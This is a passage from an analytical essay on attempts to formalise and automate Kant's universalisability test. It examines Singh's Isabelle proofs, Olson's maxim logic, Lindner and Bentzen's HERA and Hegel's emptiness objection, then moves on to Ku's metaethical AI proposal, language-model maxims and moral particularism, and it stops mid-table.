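Changing the goal to getting rich shows how trouble might arise. Everyone automatically wills "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to get rich", because anyone eating breakfast is eating breakfast. Not everyone gets rich, so the maxim is ineffective and the axiom prohibits it. But nobody can avoid following it, so the prohibition contradicts the underlying logic's principle that "ought" implies "can". Singh notes that the philosophical literature does not discuss well-formedness, and she takes the discovery as evidence that formal work can teach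 philosophers about maxims.

She also used Nitpick, a tool that searches for small imaginary situations in which a statement fails. It found one in which the underlying logic holds but the Formula of Universal Law does not, so the formula doesn't already follow from the logic. After she added the formula as an axiom, Nitpick found a situation with one world and two people in which all the axioms held, so they are consistent.

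### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Singh applied the system to two disputes about Kant's views on lying. In the first, critics say that his prohibition on lies would also rule out jokes that contain false statements. Korsgaard answered in a later article that a lie has to deceive someone to achieve its purpose and a joke does not. Singh therefore defines a lie as a maxim of knowingly saying something false for a goal that requires someone to believe it. A joke involves the same act, but its goal does not require belief. She adds a "convention of trust," under which nobody will believe a particular false statement if everyone makes it. Isabelle accepted proofs that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

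In the second dispute, a murderer, Bill, comes to the door and asks for Sara, who is hiding inside. Critics argue that Kant's formula forbids lying to him, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing people. Korsgaard replies that Bill has to conceal his plan, so he assumes that the person at the door does not know he is a murderer, and a lie would still deceive him even if everyone lied to murderers. Isabelle accepted a proof that this lie is permissible. Singh reports that Korsgaard limits her argument to a murderer who hides his intentions, and thinks the right response to one who announces them is to refuse to answer.

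Korsgaard's arguments support these verdicts, but the proofs do not follow her arguments. Singh prints each proof with the assumptions it cites. The lying proof cites three: the maxim has three parts, it is well formed, and its circumstances hold. It uses neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust, so the same proof would prohibit any other maxim that met those three assumptions.

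The cause seems to be the definition of a well-formed maxim, which Singh writes as:

∀w ( ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)) )

In classical logic, "if C then G" is false only when C is true and G is false. Read literally, the definition therefore requires that, at every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet, and s does not do the act. But someone who never does the act in those circumstances does not will the maxim, so there is no world in which everyone wills it. The statement "whenever everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is then true because no world could make it false. So every well-formed maxim counts as not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits all of them, including "when hungry, eat lunch to feel full".

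Nitpick's first result fits this reading. It is a situation with one person and one world, in which the circumstances hold, the person does not act, and the goal is unmet.

The axiom can only prohibit, so it cannot establish the two permissions, and neither proof cites it. Singh comments that the murderer proof leaves out the common-sense assumptions because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. But failing to prove that an act is prohibited does not prove that it is permissible. Singh also assumes that the joke and the lie to Bill are well formed, so on the literal reading the axiom prohibits both. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does in deontic logic, her assumptions about each case contradict the axiom, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

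Singh describes the condition in words as requiring that the circumstances, C, do not contain the act or the goal. That would require only that C *can* hold without them, which she could express by moving each "not" in front of "at every world". Someone would then have to rerun the proofs, and the proof about lying should need the premises about lying. Isabelle made no error, since it checks only whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, not whether the definitions mean what their author intended.

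### Eight tests of faithfulness

Singh also wrote eight tests to measure how well a formalisation matches Kantian ethics. She compared her system with Kroy's formula, which she programmed herself, and with the bare deontic logic.

| Test | Bare logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the bare logic | no | yes | yes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | no | yes | yes |
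| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| "Ought to do A and B" equals "ought to do A, and ought to do B" | no | no | yes |
| It prohibits acts that not everyone could do | no | no | yes |
| It represents maxims, not just acts | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit conventional acts | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts | no | no | yes |

The result is less decisive than it looks because Singh chose the tests, drawing on moral intuition and the literature, and checked her definitions against them as she wrote. Her perfect score shows that she met her own specification, which Kroy was not trying to meet.

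Some of the tests are also easy to pass for the wrong reason. A system that prohibits every well-formed maxim will pass a test that only requires it to prohibit a conventional or natural act. None of the eight tests checks whether the system permits something harmless, such as eating lunch. Such a test might have exposed the problem with well-formedness.

The fourth test requires that anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. Philosophers still dispute this theorem, and Nair's case of the former girlfriend's wedding is a proposed counterexample. Those who accept the counterexample would count passing this test as a fault.

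Singh describes her system as the middle part of a future "ethics engine" and does not claim that it is ready for use. One of the other parts would turn a real situation into a maxim, and another would turn the verdict into advice. She has not built either, so a person still has to write the maxim, and she acknowledges that someone could tailor the maxim's circumstances to get a favourable result.

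### Olson's rules

Olson also adopts the practical reading but builds a new logic for it, with separate symbols for doing, causing and willing. A maxim has the form For(φ₁, φ₂), meaning "I will do φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂". It leaves out circumstances, because Olson wants to avoid the tailoring problem. The logic has six special rules:

- **R1:** If an act causes a result, then whenever the agent does the act, the result holds.
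- **R2:** Anyone who wills something does not will its opposite.
- **R3:** If one statement implies another, anyone who wills the first wills the second.
- **R4:** Willing has preconditions, such as being alive.
- **R5:** Anyone who acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose.
- **R6:** If someone acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.

Olson turns universalisation into a replacement of names by variables. The agent's name and every name in the purpose become "every". Any other name in the act becomes "some". Suppose Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan to get money for travelling. Karli becomes "every agent" and Jan becomes "some agent", which gives:

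∀a₁ ( Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)) )

Under the universalized maxim, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. A program could replace the single agent with everyone without understanding what a promise is.

The test starts with a set of background premises and adds the assumptions that Karli wills the universal law and that she wills her own maxim. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows. Olson also adds a *closed-world assumption*, which treats a statement as false if it can't be proved. A maxim therefore counts as impermissible unless it can be proved permissible.

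### A murder, line by line

Olson's second example adapts Korsgaard's job candidate. Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate, so that she will be hired over Jan and hold job j securely:

For( Does(karli, murder(jan)), HiredOver(karli, j, jan) ∧ SecurelyPoss(karli, j) )

Jan's name appears in the purpose this time, so it becomes "every". The universal law is that everyone who wills to be hired over another person, and to hold the job securely, murders that person. The proof needs two background premises:

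- **B1:** Murdering a rival causes someone to be hired over the rival and hold the job securely only if nobody murders the murderer.
- **B2:** Someone other than Karli wills to be hired over Karli and hold job j securely.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose Karli wills the universal law.
2. Suppose she also wills her maxim.
3. By B2, there is someone, X, who wills to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, X murders Karli.
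4. By B1, if X murders Karli, then murdering Jan does not cause Karli to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely.
5. The universal law therefore implies that Karli's plan does not work. She wills the law, so by R3 she wills that her plan does not work.
6. By R2, she does not will that her plan works.
7. By R6, acting on the maxim implies that the plan works. She wills the maxim, so by R3 she wills that the plan works.
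8. Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson reports no computer implementation, and the written proof contains a small error that Isabelle would have caught. Line 7 cites R5 for a causal claim, but R5 provides only the act and the purpose. The causal claim comes from R6, which Olson cites correctly in the proof about promising, and the argument still holds once the citation is corrected.

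Line 3 depends on B2, which Olson defends by saying that Karli can never be certain that nobody else wants her job. It also depends on where Jan's name appears. If Karli described her purpose only as holding the job securely, Jan's name would appear in the act but not in the purpose. The universal law would then be that everyone who wants to hold a job securely murders *someone*. X could obey that law by murdering somebody other than Karli, so the proof would fail at line 3.

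Line 5 has a more serious difficulty. Modal logics usually allow a step like R3 only when logic alone guarantees the implication. Here the implication also depends on B1 and B2, which are claims about the world. If R3 can use those claims, it can use any other background fact.

Suppose Karli plans to earn her travel money by working, and the background includes the fact that she has no travel money yet. In classical logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its second half is true, so "If Karli has travel money, then Karli has no travel money" is true. She wills to have the money, so by R3 she wills not to have it, which R2 rules out. The test would prohibit working for money, along with every other plan to achieve something the background describes as not yet achieved. The rules as written do not specify which facts carry over into the world Karli imagines, and Olson would have to specify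 this to prevent the problem.

### Promises, surgery and helping others

The proof about the false promise has the same structure and uses three premises. The first is that someone else also wills to have travel money. The second is that a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it. The third is that people believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones. The third premise is too strong, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere would destroy everyone's trust, and honest borrowers would get no money either. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional abuse and that "all" and "some" cannot express this. Later versions may use logical terms for "few" and "most".

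Olson contrasts the murder with a case in which Karli is a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. This maxim is permissible, because cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it. That seems right, and it shows why it helps to test purposes as well as acts. But Olson states the verdict without proving it. Proving a maxim permissible requires showing that no contradiction follows from any of the premises, whereas a single contradiction is enough to prove it impermissible.

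In the third example, Karli plans never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. The premises are that everyone wills to have leisure and that nobody stays alive without help from someone else. Under the universal law nobody helps anybody, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive. But by R4 she has to be alive to will anything, so by R3 she also wills that she is alive.

Olson uses the difference between these proofs to separate Kant's two kinds of contradiction. In the promise and murder cases, Karli wills both that her act causes her purpose and that it does not. This contradiction in conception creates a strict duty never to do the act for that purpose. In the third case, the contradiction concerns something that all willing requires. This contradiction in the will creates a duty to help sometimes and to some extent.

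The rules may also cover the revenge killing that Korsgaard left open, although Olson does not discuss it. Suppose Karli wants only to see Jan dead, and someone else wants to see Karli dead. Under the universal law, that person would kill Karli, so she wills a world in which she is not alive, as in the case of never helping. But this is a contradiction in the will, so it would create only a duty to refrain from revenge killing sometimes and to some extent. Korsgaard objected to the same result when defenders of the logical reading used the second test to condemn the mother who kills her children.

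Olson also concludes that Karli must help someone. In the logic, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Taken literally, the theorem is that Karli has an obligation to help someone *in order to have leisure time*, which is a strange reason for helping. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues against this kind of inference, claiming that the tests alone would leave us with no obligatory maxims and that the failure of one maxim does not create a duty to adopt its contradictory. Olson's theorem does not answer that argument, because it follows from the definition of "obligatory".

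### Using people as means

Korsgaard thought that another of Kant's formulas, the Formula of Humanity, deals with revenge and hatred without difficulty. It requires people to treat everyone, including themselves, always as an end and never merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen turned it into a test that involves no universalisation and runs as part of HERA, a Python library.

The user describes a case as a small causal model. It lists the possible actions, their consequences, the goal of each action, and whether each action or consequence affects each person for better or worse. One thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lindner and Bentzen then define the two parts of Kant's formula:

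- **Treated as an end:** at least one goal of the action affects the person positively, and none affects them negatively.
- **Treated as a means, first reading:** the action or one of its consequences affects the person and also causes one of the goals.
- **Treated as a means, second reading:** the action or any of its direct consequences affects the person, whether or not it helps to bring about a goal.

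An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. The models contain a finite number of true-or-false variables and no causal loops, so the program can check every case and always finishes.

A revenge killing fails on either reading, because the act affects the victim and its goal harms them. A false promise fails for a similar reason. If Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends never to repay her, the loan affects her and his goal leaves her worse off. This result doesn't depend on whether people would still believe such promises if everyone made them.

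The choice of reading matters in the trolley problem, where someone can pull a lever to divert a tram from five people towards one. On the first reading, pulling the lever is permitted because the person on the side track is not a means, since the five would still live if that person survived. On the second reading, pulling the lever is forbidden because it directly causes the person's death, which makes them a means, and none of the goals benefits them. Lindner and Bentzen think the first reading is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, but leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

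The test can also forbid acts that harm nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Alice's pleasure is a step towards his goal but not part of it, so he treats her merely as a means, and the program rejects the gift. If he adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the program accepts it. Lindner and Bentzen take this as a sign of how demanding Kant's principle is. By the same reasoning, a taxi passenger has to include the driver's earnings among their goals.

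Kant's wider duties are harder to capture. If Bob walks past while Alice is drowning, he is not using her for anything, so the test permits it. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, which requires choosing a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, Bob must rescue Alice. But it does not settle Kant's example of someone who neglects a talent and enjoys an easy life, because the goals of practising and relaxing each benefit only that person. Lindner and Bentzen leave this example unsolved.

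## Where do the values in a formal test come from?

A person has to word the maxim and write down the background premises before any formal version of Kant's test can return a verdict. If the wording and premises settle the verdict, the test may contribute very little. Philosophers raised this objection to Kant's test long before anyone tried to automate his ethics.

### Hegel's charge

The best-known version is in *Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, the English edition of a book the German philosopher published around 1820. Hegel praises Kant for grounding duty in the will's own freedom, but he thinks a morality that stops there is an "empty formalism". He argues that the absence of contradiction alone cannot pick out any particular duty. A world without property or families involves no contradiction, and neither does the death of the whole human race. Theft and murder produce a contradiction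 only if we have already established that property and human life are to exist and be respected, because "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something". Hegel adds that the principle is easy to apply once someone supplies that content.

Hegel is right that the worlds he lists contain no contradiction, including one where property has disappeared because everyone stole. But Kant's test compares that world with the thief's own plan. On Korsgaard's practical reading, a world without property conflicts with the thief's purpose of having a watch to keep. The "something" that Hegel asked for is, on this reading, the thief's purpose, so nobody has to assume beforehand that property is good.

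This reply works only if the thief wants to own things. Suppose someone empties a shop as a protest, hoping to end property. If everyone did the same, the protester would succeed. To condemn the theft, we would have to add, as Hegel said, that property ought to exist. His charge is therefore right about wrongdoers who want to end the practice they abuse, but not about those who rely on it.

Olson claims that the logic described above can judge maxims without built-in moral intuition, given enough non-normative background knowledge. That would answer Hegel, but values could still enter through R4, the rule that willing has preconditions. Olson argues that being alive is one precondition and mentions being free as another, but does not give a complete list. Suppose a programmer adds that nobody can will anything without owning some property. A maxim whose universal law would abolish property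 would then lead to a contradiction in the will, and the protester would fail the test. The added precondition would look like a fact about agency, but it would be the content that Hegel said someone had to presuppose.

### One act, many descriptions

Sanwoolu (2025) reports in *Kantian Deontology for AI* that the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, and later Jonathan Dancy, argued that Kant's principle can assess a finished maxim but cannot tell us how to formulate one. The formulation matters because any act fits many true descriptions, and the verdict can change with the description.

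Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would act on it, and lenders would go on trusting almost everybody, so the maxim passes the test. Singh points out that rejecting it on the grounds that a person's name is morally irrelevant requires a definition of moral relevance.

A ban on proper names, like the one in Gensler's definition of a universal property, would stop John Doe from using his name, but he could get the same result by listing his height, his date of birth and the exact sum he owes until the description fitted nobody else.

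People also reword maxims for respectable reasons. Some critics worry that Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man, because if all men did so, people would stop having children. According to Singh, Kantians often answer that the real maxim is to marry the man one loves in order to spend one's life with him, which everyone could follow. She says that finding this wording takes the social knowledge that love generally leads people to marry. Both wordings accurately describe the same marriage. The second is clearly better, but people may prefer it partly because they already believe that the marriage is permissible. If so, they are using the verdict to choose the maxim, although the test is supposed to use the maxim to reach the verdict.

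Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring, but someone can also tailor the act. Olson's example describes Karli's murder of Jan, the rival candidate, as destroying a collection of cells. Olson says only that the test may then permit the murder. It could do so because the rule for universalising replaces the particular thing in the act with "some". The universal law becomes that everyone who wills to be hired over another person, and to hold the job securely, destroys *some* collection of cells. A rival can obey that law by scratching an elbow, which destroys skin cells. Nobody has to kill Karli, so the contradiction in the murder proof doesn't arise.

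Adding the true premise that destroying these cells kills Jan would not help. That premise describes what Karli does to Jan, but her rivals could still obey the universal law without killing anyone. So someone has to correct the description before it is universalised.

Hegel also objected to this kind of redescription. An arsonist who holds a torch to one square inch of wood sets fire to a house, and a murderer injures a life, not merely a piece of flesh. For Hegel, the wider description belongs to the act, and a thinking person is answerable for it. That seems right about arson and murder, but a programmer could not apply it as a rule without knowing which whole each part belongs to and which wholes matter.

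### How much the Kantian replies concede

One reply is that people cannot choose their maxims by choosing how to word them. Singh takes her three-part form of the maxim from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, and treats a maxim as the principle a person understands themselves as acting on. If John Doe would tell the same lie if he had a different name, his name is not part of his maxim. Hooker and Kim made the same check when they asked whether the ambulance driver would also use the siren to collect the children.

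This makes the choice of description depend on facts about the person. A program would need to know what John Doe would do in situations that never arise, and he may not know that himself. Under this reply, the test would also wrongly pass someone whose real reasons are peculiar, such as a man who sincerely thinks that his name entitles him to lie. According to Olson, O'Neill and Barbara Herman have argued that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgement.

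Herman replies that people come to a situation already trained to notice certain features. She calls what they have learned *rules of moral salience*. In Sanwoolu's summary, these rules mark features that need moral attention, such as someone's pain, without assigning them a weight or giving a verdict. People learn the rules through moral education and socialisation, and the rules shape what they perceive. Herman also holds that the moral law grounds the rules, but Sanwoolu, following the Kant scholar Bremner, finds no solid basis for this in Kant's texts.

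Herman's account describes well how decent people use the test, but most of Hegel's objection still holds, because the training comes before the test and determines what the test examines. A programmer could store the rules of salience as a list, but whoever wrote the list would be deciding what matters morally.

Sanwoolu prefers to rely on what Kant called practical judgement, which moves back and forth between a general maxim and the particular case. Suppose Toby used duress to make someone promise him $5,000. The promiser starts from the maxim of always keeping promises, notices the duress, and revises the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress. The promiser then tests the revised maxim and finds that it can be universalised.

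The test contributes little to the verdict in this example. "Break promises made to people called Toby, to save money" would also pass, because the person would still keep the $5,000 if everyone followed it. To tell the two maxims apart, the person had to know before running the test that duress matters and Toby's name does not.

Korsgaard's practical reading suggests a more mechanical answer, although she did not propose it as a rule for programmers. If the test is whether an act would still achieve its purpose, the description should include the features that make the act work. John Doe's lie gets him the money because the lender believes him, not because of his name. Destroying cells gets Karli the job only because those cells keep Jan alive. A program with a good causal model could identify these features, so this approach relies less on judgement than Herman's rules do.

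But the check removes only details that the action doesn't depend on. Suppose only one forger in the world can imitate a certain banker's signature. The forgery depends on that skill, so the skill belongs in the description. If everyone with the skill used it for money, there would still be only one forger, and the fraud would still succeed. The maxim therefore passes, and to reject it, someone has to object that such a rare skill should not count.

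### Which lines of the proof do the work?

Hegel's charge can be tested on Olson's proofs by removing the universal law and checking whether the contradiction remains. The proof about Karli's false promise to Jan has three background premises:

- **B1:** Someone else also wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

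The following derivation is not in Olson's paper, though it uses only Olson's premises and rules.

1. Suppose Karli wills her maxim.
2. By R5, acting on the maxim includes making the false promise. By R3, Karli therefore wills that she makes a false promise.
3. By B3, if anyone makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. By R3, she wills that nobody believes them.
4. By B2, a promise that nobody believes brings in no money. By R3, she wills that her false promise does not bring her money.
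5. By R2, she does not will that her false promise brings her money.
6. By R6, acting on the maxim implies that the false promise does bring her money. By R3, she wills that it does.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other.

These lines use neither the universal law nor B1. Olson's own proof uses both, but only to establish that somebody makes a false promise. Karli's maxim already establishes that, because she makes one herself.

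So the result of this proof follows from B3, and universalisation isn't needed. If B3 were true, Karli's promise would fail even if nobody else ever lied. That would make her plan foolish, but Kant was concerned with false promises that succeed because other people are honest.

A weaker premise would repair the proof, namely that nobody believes promises to repay if *everyone* who wants travel money makes false ones. Karli's single false promise is then not enough to destroy trust, and the contradiction arises only under the universal law. The weaker premise allows for occasional abuse without the terms for "few" and "most" that Olson hopes to add, but it doesn't settle what happens when most people lie and some do not.

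The murder proof does need the universal law. Without it, Karli's maxim implies only that she murders Jan and that the murder gets her the job, which she can get only if nobody murders her. Those claims are consistent. The universal law creates the contradiction by implying that another candidate kills her. The proof about never helping anyone needs the law too, because Karli's refusal to help others doesn't prevent them from helping her.

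Universalisation therefore contributes to the verdict in two of Olson's three examples, which is more than Hegel allowed. But it can also condemn plainly acceptable actions. Suppose Karli plans to outperform Jan at the interview in order to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. Olson does not consider this case, but we can adapt the murder proof by replacing "murders" with "outperforms" throughout. The first premise becomes that outperforming a rival secures the job only if nobody outperforms you, which is at least as plausible as the original. The second premise, that someone else wants to be hired over Karli, stays the same. The universal law then implies that this person outperforms Karli, so her plan fails and the test forbids it.

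A defender could sensibly reword the act as *preparing* for the interview, since preparation can succeed even when other candidates prepare too. But someone makes this correction only after noticing that the verdict is wrong, and nothing in the proof indicates an error. The logic represents "murder" only as a symbol with some premises about it, so any other act with the same premises receives the same verdict.

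### What happens when a premise is missing?

Leaving out a premise can also decide a case. If we delete all the background premises from Olson's three examples, no contradiction follows, and the test permits the false promise, the murder and the refusal to help. Hegel made the same point when he wrote that the absence of contradiction could justify any immoral conduct.

Singh's proof about the murderer at the door depends on a gap of this kind. She supplied three common-sense assumptions about Bill, the murderer, and Sara, who is hiding inside:

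- The lie protects Sara only if Bill believes that she is not at home.
- If someone thinks a statement is a lie, they do not believe it.
- If everyone follows a maxim, then anyone who thinks you believe yourself to be in its circumstances will expect you to act on it.

Together, these assumptions almost prohibit the lie. They lack only the premise that Bill thinks you know he is a murderer. If he thought so, he would expect a lie, disbelieve it and search the house, so the maxim would defeat its own purpose when everyone followed it. Singh follows Korsgaard in omitting this premise, so the stated assumptions don't prohibit the lie, and she reports it as permissible.

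Leaving out that premise is reasonable, because Korsgaard argued for doing so. But the program cannot distinguish a premise someone rejected from one someone forgot. If Olson's surgeon operates on a patient who never consented, and the case description omits this, the test will approve the operation just as it approves surgery on a willing patient.

### Premises, verdicts and brains

Because the premises are written by hand, anyone can read B3, see that it is too strong and propose a weaker one. But someone has to think of every premise that matters.

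Learning from people's verdicts, as MedEthEx did from ethicists, avoids that labour, but the program then learns the judges' mistakes too. With a large training set, it can also be hard to find out which value went wrong. Singh's example is Delphi, a deep-learning system trained on a dataset of human moral decisions. An early version answered that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. Singh argues that nobody could determine why, because Delphi had no explicit ethical theory.

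June Ku proposed a more ambitious source in 2019. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a computer program that would derive what we should do from facts about human brains. *Metaethics* is the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, and *metasemantics* is the study of why words and thoughts mean what they do. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult brains in it. The program would then work roughly as follows.

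1. For each brain, find the *decision algorithm* it implements, meaning a description in terms of beliefs and preferences. The description must match the brain's causal structure, summarise its behaviour as briefly as possible, and interpret the person charitably, as someone coherent who pursues their ends sensibly.
2. Work out what the person's thoughts are about. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and logical and causal combinations of them refer to everything else.
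3. Work out the person's *rational utility function*, meaning the values they would reach if they made better decisions by their own standards for what to value and how to decide. The program simulates many ways the person might develop and gives more weight to those that satisfy these standards without unrelated changes in values.
4. Combine the results for all the brains into one social ranking of outcomes.

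Ku wrote this out as code and reported automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones. A program intended for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. Ku also acknowledges that the code uses an uncomputable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces given data, and would replace it with a finite approximation.

In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku claims to be neutral about which values people hold, because the program is supposed to discover them. Its design differs from a survey of what people want. Ku expects considerable overlap in norms among humans, but not norms that bind every possible agent.

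Several of the steps nevertheless depend on standards that the designer chose. One is charity, or how far an interpretation should go to make someone look coherent. A brain scan can't settle that, and a more generous interpreter would find different values in the same brain. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* made the related point that a being able to predict every movement from physics alone would not need to mention wants or beliefs. Ku says that attributing beliefs gives a "better explanation" of the brain, and the commenter asked who finds it better. Ku had argued earlier in the discussion that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role, which may be so, but someone still has to specify that role.

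Another reader asked how the program would recognise a distortion, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku defines distortions as changes in values that do not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards, such as changes caused by noise or mere association. This answers the question by measuring people against their own standards rather than the programmer's. But a person's standards can be terrible. If every standard a fanatic appeals to on reflection supports the fanaticism, the program will preserve that fanaticism, much as Gensler's consistency test passes a Nazi who is sincerely willing to die.

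*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the assumption that human behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy preferences, and it rejects preferences as the basis of what is right. If that criticism is correct, some of what people care about will not fit the utility functions that Ku's program looks for.

Even a perfect account of the standards people use on reflection only describes people, which leaves a gap between "is" and "ought". Ku bridges the gap with a theory of meaning on which thoughts about what we should do are about the results of those standards. In *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo (2025) argue against using such theories to justify ethical conclusions. One reason for caution is that we would probably reject a theory of meaning if it implied that torture was fine. Our moral views would then be helping to support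 the theory, so it could not be their independent foundation.

The choice of description also matters in the fourth step. A reader pointed out that the social compromise depends on how the program divides the world into outcomes, because merging two outcomes that everyone regards as the same changes how far apart people's rankings are. Suppose we measure that distance by counting the pairs of outcomes on which two people disagree. If one person prefers a night-time road repair to a daytime one and the other prefers the reverse, they disagree on one pair. If we divide the night-time repair into one with yellow signs and one with orange signs, they disagree on two, although neither cares about signs. Ku replied that the first version assumes someone has supplied the list of outcomes.

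### Asking a language model for the maxim

Singh says that translating real situations into logical form is an open problem. Her example is a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The program must first produce a maxim that states the circumstances (a war), the act (bombing a factory beside a hospital) and the goal (a quick end to the war). Leaving out the hospital would give a different maxim and perhaps a different verdict. Singh suggests that programmers might find rules for deciding which circumstances are relevant, or that machine learning might supply the maxims.

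Sanwoolu explores the second idea with large language models, which learn from a great deal of text. Most are transformers, which use *self-attention* to weigh how much each word in a passage bears on every other word. Sanwoolu argues that self-attention is a functional equivalent of practical judgement and could let a model pick out morally important facts. But self-attention relates words to each other and contains no standard of moral importance. If a model does pick out the right facts, it has probably learned to do so from text in which people treat those facts as important. The values would then come from the people who wrote the text, as they came from ethicists in MedEthEx.

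Sanwoolu illustrates the proposal with a short exchange with Google's Gemini. The prompt stated that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and it asked for his maxim and whether it could be universalised. Sanwoolu then asked for other possible maxims behind the same act. The replies included these three:

| Maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven to bake bread, even though it wastes energy and resources | fails |
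| Use whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency | probably fails |
| Use the inefficient oven because a better one is too expensive | described as "trickier" |

This illustration covers one invented case and a model from 2024. Sanwoolu did not repeat the prompts or score the answers, so we cannot infer from it how often such a model chooses a suitable maxim. A proper measurement would require many cases, several equivalent descriptions of each, and a count of how often the maxim and the verdict changed.

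Even so, the first answer contains a mistake that matters for any automatic translation. Gemini rejected the maxim because wasting resources would conflict with a desire to have them in future and with the need for a sustainable environment. On the practical reading, the conflict has to be with Harry's own purpose, which was to bake bread. Unless energy ran out altogether, he could still do that in a world full of inefficient ovens. Gemini added the concern for the environment, possibly because the question included the word "inefficient". If Sanwoolu had written that Harry baked bread for a sick neighbour, Gemini might have proposed a maxim about kindness for the same act.

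## Can moral judgement be written down as rules?

People have to notice which facts matter before they can test a maxim. Barbara Herman thinks they notice these facts using learned rules of moral salience, which a programmer might hope to write down. Some philosophers doubt that any list of these rules could be complete. *Moral particularism* is the view that good moral judgement does not depend on principles, and the opposing view is called *generalism*.

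The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two kinds of principle that a particularist may reject. Under an *absolute* principle, every act of a certain type is wrong overall, whatever else is true of it. Under a *contributory* principle, a certain feature always counts against an act, but other features may count for more. An absolute principle against breaking promises makes it wrong to break one even to save a life, whereas under a contributory principle, saving the life may outweigh the broken promise. If one absolute principle forbids an act that another requires, at least one of them is false. Contributory principles can conflict without either being false, but people must then work out the balance themselves.

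### Kindness and "add 2"

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts with a kind person rather than a principle. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, an ability McDowell compares to perception. Sometimes an act will upset one person but another has a right to it, and a kind person has to see that the right matters more. A rule about feelings alone would therefore not capture kindness. McDowell concludes that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, and he extends the argument to all the virtues.

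McDowell argues that a good person's judgement cannot be explained as a deduction from a general principle and the facts of the case, because nobody could write the principle. However carefully people drew up a moral code, they would meet cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This would not have to mean that they had changed their minds, because no formula had captured their view in the first place.

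McDowell gives little direct argument for this, beyond citing Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He mainly argues against the assumption that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle that someone could state. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that this is the same rule. The earlier answers fit "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4" just as well as "add 2", so they can't prove that a mechanism in the pupil's mind guarantees correct answers later. McDowell thinks that if we can't find such a mechanism behind simple arithmetic, we should not demand one behind moral judgement.

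This is a good reply to people who think judgement without a stated principle must be irrational, but it does not show that a computer cannot make moral judgements. Adding 2 is among the easiest things to compute, so if Wittgenstein's example ruled out an algorithm for ethics, it would rule out one for arithmetic too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that this kind of argument seems to apply wherever people use concepts, so it reveals nothing special about morality.

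Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, use the same example to reach a different conclusion. They assume that human moral reasoning is a form of computation, so a program could in principle contain any moral rule. But they doubt that programmers could know they had written the rule they intended. Following a rule correctly depends on a community that can correct mistakes. This is still true when the rule is written as code, because the code may contain errors and people still have to compare its output with what they meant.

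Seo and Thorson discuss Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. His orders were to report any apparent launch. Petrov doubted that the warning could have passed all of the system's 28 or 29 security levels, and radar operators had reported nothing, so he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Seo and Thorson hold that some set of rules must reproduce his decision, but they ask how a programmer could have identified those rules.

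A rule that reproduces one decision is easy to find. "Report a malfunction whenever the computers show five missiles" reproduces Petrov's, but it would give the wrong answer in a real attack by five missiles. The programmer needs a rule that also works in other cases, and Petrov's decision does not determine that rule.

### A reason that changes sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives a more specific argument against principles. His *holism of reasons* is the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Reasons for belief can work this way too. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue.

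The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates holism with a funny remark. The table develops that example, with a sleeping baby added.

| Situation | Effect of the remark being funny |
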